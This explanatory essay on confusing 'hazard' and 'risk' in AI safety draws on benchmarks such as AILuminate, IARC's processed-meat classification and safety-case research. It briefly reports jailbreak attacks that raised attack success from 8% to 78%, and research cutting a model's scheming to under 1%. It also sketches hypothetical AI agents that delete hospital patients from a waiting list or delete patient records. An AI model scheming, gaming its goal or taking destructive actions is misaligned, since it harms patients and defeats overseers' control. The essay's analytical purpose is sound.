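Still, the comparison between the two columns is much more reliable than either total. The factor of 20 comes entirely from the 5%, so errors in the number of attackers or the cost of an attack do not affect it. But it assumes that the attackers the safeguards stop are as capable as the one who gets through. If they are less skilled, and the model would make the difference for only 0.5% of them, removing the safeguards would raise the total to 0.115 attacks a year, about six times the original figure. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for overlooking such dependencies.

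People who produce estimates know about these problems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the paper on risk modelling. SaferAI's researchers have also worked on a method for quantifying AI risks. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts choose representative attack scenarios, divide each into steps, and estimate how often the attack would succeed without AI. They then use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

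Stelling and colleagues' best argument is that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then find it hard to examine. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it publishes a range, even a wide one, critics can at least object to the 5% or the 2%.

This argument is convincing for cybercrime, where there are many attackers and past attacks to learn from. It is much weaker for a loss of human control over AI, which has no comparable record, so any figure would mostly reflect the opinions of the experts who supplied it. Touzet and colleagues found that five other sectors, including nuclear power and aviation, all supplement probabilities for their worst accidents with firm guarantees against certain events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for AI, because they do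 not understand well enough how their models work internally.

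## What goes wrong when hazard and risk are confused?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes writers on AI for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, and risk as the probability and severity of the hazard becoming reality. "Threat" is a security term for a danger to the system. Khlaaf warns that people who use these terms without doing the work they require may give others a false sense of safety.

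Khlaaf illustrates the difference with the hazard of a language model writing biased text that harms some groups or benefits others. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement may injure several people physically or mentally, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

The example separates the hazard from its ratings, but it rates the probability of one event, the biased text, and the severity of another, an injury that may not follow. Suppose one answer in 100 is biased and one biased answer in 10,000 leads to an injury. The probability of injury is then one in a million per answer, far below "occasional". Guide 51 avoids this problem by applying the probability to the harm.

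Any such rating also depends on where people use the model. Khlaaf therefore proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in the rain. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, covering the users, the people affected and how harm could reach them.

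One of Khlaaf's sample entries is an AI system that looks for skin cancer. The hazard is that its training data represent some groups poorly, and the trigger is using it on non-white skin, where it may miss a cancer. The probability of a missed cancer depends on who the patients are, even though the training data are the same in every clinic. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf argues that waiting until someone can assess them all would be unproductive.

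### A hazard reported as a risk

A well-known example of this confusion concerns processed meat. In October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, put it in Group 1, the category for things with the strongest evidence that they cause cancer. Tobacco smoking and asbestos are in the same group, so readers can wrongly conclude that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

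WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that IARC's categories grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. WHO calls the first "hazard assessment" and the second "risk characterization". Red meat is in the second-highest category, Group 2A, because the evidence that it causes cancer is weaker than Group 1 requires. Better studies could move it to Group 1 without any change in how dangerous it is to eat.

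The risks from processed meat and tobacco are very different. IARC's experts concluded that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, according to the Union for International Cancer Control. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, a page from The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 in every 1,000 people would get colorectal cancer without eating processed meat, and 5 in every 1,000 non-smokers would get lung cancer. Eating 50 grams of processed meat a day would then add 9 cases of colorectal cancer per 1,000 people, while smoking would add about 95 cases of lung cancer.

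Confusing hazard with risk can also make people dismiss a real hazard. Euronews (2015) reported that the North American Meat Institute responded to the classification by pointing out that IARC had also linked sunshine, coffee and night work with cancer. The comparison is a fair warning against reading IARC's list as a ranking of dangers, but it is not an argument against the classification, since sunshine can cause cancer.

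A finding that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold resembles IARC's classification, because it concerns what the model can do. The developers who strengthened their safeguards in 2025 had weaker evidence, since they had only failed to rule out that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A newspaper that reported this as a high risk of a biological attack would be claiming a probability that the tests had not measured.

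### A low risk taken for the absence of a hazard

The opposite mistake is to cross a hazard off the list because its estimated risk is low, and not look at it again when circumstances change. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that can illustrate this, although nobody on the project made the mistake. The project's AI system looks for a type of electrical fault in power grids that is hard to detect and can start wildfires. The team went through some of the hazards on a list of 24 and decided which mattered for this system.

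They set aside discriminatory bias in the training data because the data consisted only of voltage and current measurements. They also decided that deliberate attacks on the system's input were not the main concern, because the effort required made them "extremely unlikely". The decision about bias rests on the absence of the hazard, whereas the decision about attacks rests only on a low probability.

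In the project, the AI system alerts a human, who decides what to do. Suppose the grid's operator later lets the system cut off the power by itself. An attacker who fooled it could then black out a town, and might think that worth a lot of effort. If the old assessment only marked attacks "not relevant", the operator might not think to reconsider them. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring a written reason for every hazard a team leaves out, so a later team can check whether the reason still holds.

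Safety tests can cause the same problem. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test, that the industry consortium MLCommons developed for chatbots. The benchmark lets users leave out "contextual" hazards, such as sexual content, when they are harmless in a particular application. A company might sensibly do this for a tool that helps adults write novels. If it later put the same model into a homework app, it would have no test result for sexual content, which would now be a very important category.

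### A benchmark score read as a probability of harm

AILuminate tests a chatbot on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and defamation. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. The prompts are written as if by malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom know simple tricks such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models then judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules, and the score is the percentage of responses judged to violate them.

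MLCommons turns the score into a grade, mostly by comparing it with a reference based on two small, openly available models that did well on the test. A system is "Good" if it has 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" if it has at least three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute limit, of 0.1% violations.

Ghosh and colleagues define "hazard" as Guide 51 does, and state that they did not develop their categories for assessing "the risk of actual harm". Their wording is less careful in an earlier passage, which describes physical hazards as "threats" and non-physical ones as "risks". MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, says that a good grade indicates "low or lower risk" than the reference, within the scope of the test, and warns that it does not mean a system is risk-free.

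If a chatbot scores 1% in the self-harm category, 10 of the 1,000 test prompts produced a violation. This does not mean that 1% of users will come to harm, since most users never send such prompts and a bad answer does not always lead to an injury. Even correct medical advice is a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, because the rules for medical, legal and financial advice check for a disclaimer and not for accuracy. An answer that gives a dangerously wrong dose passes if it includes the disclaimer.

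The score can also make a system look safer than it is. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve its attacks on a model, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but safety performance fell in every model tested when the prompts were designed to get around safeguards.

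Some benchmark makers do present their scores as probabilities. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied solely or mainly on the proportion of passes and failures. Some of these described the proportions as "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues recommend calling them "observed frequencies" instead, and multiplying them by how often real users make that kind of request:

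estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| | Self-harm | Hate and toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts refused | 97.8% | 95.1% |
| Share of real requests | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Estimated frequency of unsafe answers | About 1 in 91,000 requests | About 1 in 15,000 requests |

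The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of six. Even these frequencies are not risks, because they leave out what happens after the answer and how bad the consequences are. One answer that encourages suicide may do more harm than many insults.

Yu and colleagues estimate a loss in dollars for a different example. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. They estimate that a medium-sized platform receives 3.6 million requests a year and that about 1% of these are relevant attempts to get around the safeguards. They also estimate that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, with average damages of about $31,600. Multiplying these figures by the failure rate gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A platform with a million daily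 users could expect to lose at least a hundred times as much with the same 0.6% failure rate.

### A safeguard described as removing the hazard

Engineers try to remove a hazard before they add safeguards against it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply this order to a model that has learned from its training data how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The data set is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous passage, so the developer uses human ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards, such as teaching the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

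Each of these measures reduces the risk, but the knowledge is still in the model. Someone at the company, whom engineers call the risk owner, has to accept the residual risk or pay for more safeguards. Safeguards can also have side effects. For example, training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, according to Feakins and colleagues. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept that too.

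In another example from Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reduced a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Feakins and colleagues treat the remaining scheming as a residual risk that the developer may choose to accept. A developer that announced it had "removed" scheming would give its customers no reason to watch for the remaining cases.

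In MLCommons' results, the small model Ministral 8B and the larger Mistral Large each earned "Good" with a filter on their output, but only "Fair" without one. The filter helps, but it does not change the model. If a seller claimed that the filter had removed the hazard, a buyer might switch it off to save money and end up with a "Fair" system.

A published template for safety cases comes close to this error when it claims that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" (quoted by Feakins and colleagues). The template is for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the claim does not rest on a safeguard. Feakins and colleagues object that the template moves from evidence to conclusion without an argument. "No risk" is also too strong, because tests that find no dangerous ability lower the probability that the model has one but cannot reduce it to zero.

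Feakins and colleagues themselves sometimes use the terms inconsistently. They quote Guide 51's definitions but then apply "hazardous events" to weapons capabilities and to "deceptive alignment", where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Under those definitions, both are hazards, and the hazardous event would be something like the model giving a poisoner a working recipe. If specialists in safety engineering find the terms this hard to apply to AI, the terms may be causing some of the confusion.

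### Do the engineers' terms fit AI?

Goal misspecification occurs when a developer gives an AI system a goal that differs from what the developer wants. Feakins and colleagues call this a well-established hazard, but ask when it becomes a hazardous event. That might happen when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when a superintelligent system is scheming. They also ask who should decide.

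Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system does so by deleting patients from it. Under Guide 51's definitions, the badly chosen goal is the hazard, the deletion of a patient is the hazardous event, and the harm occurs if that patient gets sicker for lack of treatment. The number of patients deleted affects the severity, but the first deletion is already a hazardous event. The definitions do not specify who decides which harms are serious enough to need an assessment. In established industries, regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and Feakins and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI.

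They also point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, multiplying probability by severity would give an infinite risk, and a one-in-a-billion chance would look as bad as a one-in-ten chance. They respond with the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the risk owner keeps reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

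This principle does not solve the problem by itself, because any reduction in an infinite risk would be worth any finite cost. A better reply is that Guide 51 does not require engineers to multiply probability by severity. They can put extinction in the highest severity category and ask how improbable it must be for them to accept the risk. They would need a longer scale than the medical-device chart described earlier, whose top category is "fatal" whether one person dies or everyone does. Severity is also infinite only if someone chooses to measure it that way. A count of deaths among people now alive could not exceed about eight billion.

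Schnitzer and colleagues consider the definitions themselves "not immediately suitable" for AI. They find Guide 51's definition of hazard rather abstract. The more concrete definition in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions. But an AI system can fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light even when every part works as designed. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's failure to do what its makers intend.

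The car industry had already dealt with part of this problem by adding a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers situations where a system may not perform as intended even though nothing has broken. Schnitzer and colleagues based their approach on SOTIF. Guide 51 never required a malfunction for something to count as a hazard, so a working defibrillator can be one.

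Their new definition also has a weakness, because a system can cause harm by doing exactly what its makers want. Khlaaf makes this point against people who treat safety as getting AI to follow human intentions. A program that writes gambling advertisements may work perfectly and still ruin some of its readers. Schnitzer and colleagues' list also includes some risk sources that are not hazards, such as poor documentation.

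Khlaaf's objection to importing engineering methods, rather than words, is harder to answer. Engineers can measure how often hardware parts fail at random, but software fails because of its design, so for software they rely more on careful development and checking. Many of these checks do not work on machine-learning models, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

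Nancy Leveson, whose theory underlies the systems-theoretic school, defines hazard differently from Guide 51. Slides by Thomas (2013) give her definition of a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Losses include injury, property damage, pollution and failed missions. Under this definition, a moving saw blade within reach of someone's hand is a hazard, but a saw blade by itself is not.

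Leveson's definition suits AI agents, which can act on their own through other software. An agent's ability to delete files is harmless in a sealed test environment but dangerous when the agent has access to a hospital's only copy of its patient records. Leveson's definition focuses on that combination of ability and access. In Guide 51's terms, the ability is a hazard and the access is a hazardous situation. Guide 51's definition is more useful to a developer who does not yet know where customers will use a model, while Leveson's is more useful to the hospital.

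A more general objection is that some harms are not caused by a single event. If many employers use slightly biased AI systems to sort job applications, a group of people may gradually lose income although no one decision stands out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should include social harms such as bias and loss of privacy. They also warn that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude useful work in philosophy and governance. But they distinguish this from applying lessons from engineering to AI, and people can use the words "hazard" and "risk" without treating AI safety as a branch of engineering.

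Processed meat shows that these words can describe gradual harm. Nobody can say which serving caused a cancer, but researchers can estimate how the risk rises with the amount eaten. Kurt Straif, who headed IARC's classification programme, said in UICC's report that the risk to an individual remained small, but that the effect on public health was important because so many people ate processed meat. In Guide 51's terms, the repeated exposure is a hazardous situation, and the analysis does not need a dramatic hazardous event.

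Measuring such a risk takes a long time, however. IARC's experts considered more than 800 studies, and the most influential evidence came from studies that had followed large groups of people over the previous 20 years. Researchers have had much less time to study people who use chatbots every day, and if chatbots keep spreading, people who never use them will be harder to find for comparison.
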